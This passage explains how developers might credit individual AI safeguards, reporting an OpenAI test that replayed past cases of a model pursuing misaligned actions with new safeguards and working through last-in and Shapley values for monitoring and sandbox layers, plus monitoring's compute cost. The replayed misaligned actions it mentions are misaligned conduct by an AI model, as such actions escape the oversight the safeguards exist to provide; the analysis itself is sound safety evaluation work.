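Of the models and statements described here, only SaferAI's cyber models divide credit, and they divide it among the ways in which AI increases harm. In their statements, the developers treat their safeguards as a package. OpenAI did the same in a test it reported in July 2026. It replayed a small set of past situations in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but the test used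 only situations where OpenAI already knew that something had gone wrong, so it can't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

A developer could extend such a test to measure single layers. Suppose that, out of 100 replayed actions, monitoring alone stops 80, a sandbox alone stops 70 and the two together stop 90. Monitoring then has a last-in value of 20 actions and the sandbox has a last-in value of 10, while their Shapley values are 50 and 40. With three layers, the developer would need eight replays to calculate both kinds of value, one for each combination of layers. The last-in values alone, which measure what each layer adds to the others, would need four replays, one with every layer on and three with a different layer switched off each time. The developer would have to test the combinations directly because safeguards can share weaknesses.

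The resources a safeguard uses are easier to measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. To decide whether to monitor another kind of work, the company would have to weigh that 20% against how much risk monitoring would remove, given that the sandbox and alignment training are already in place.
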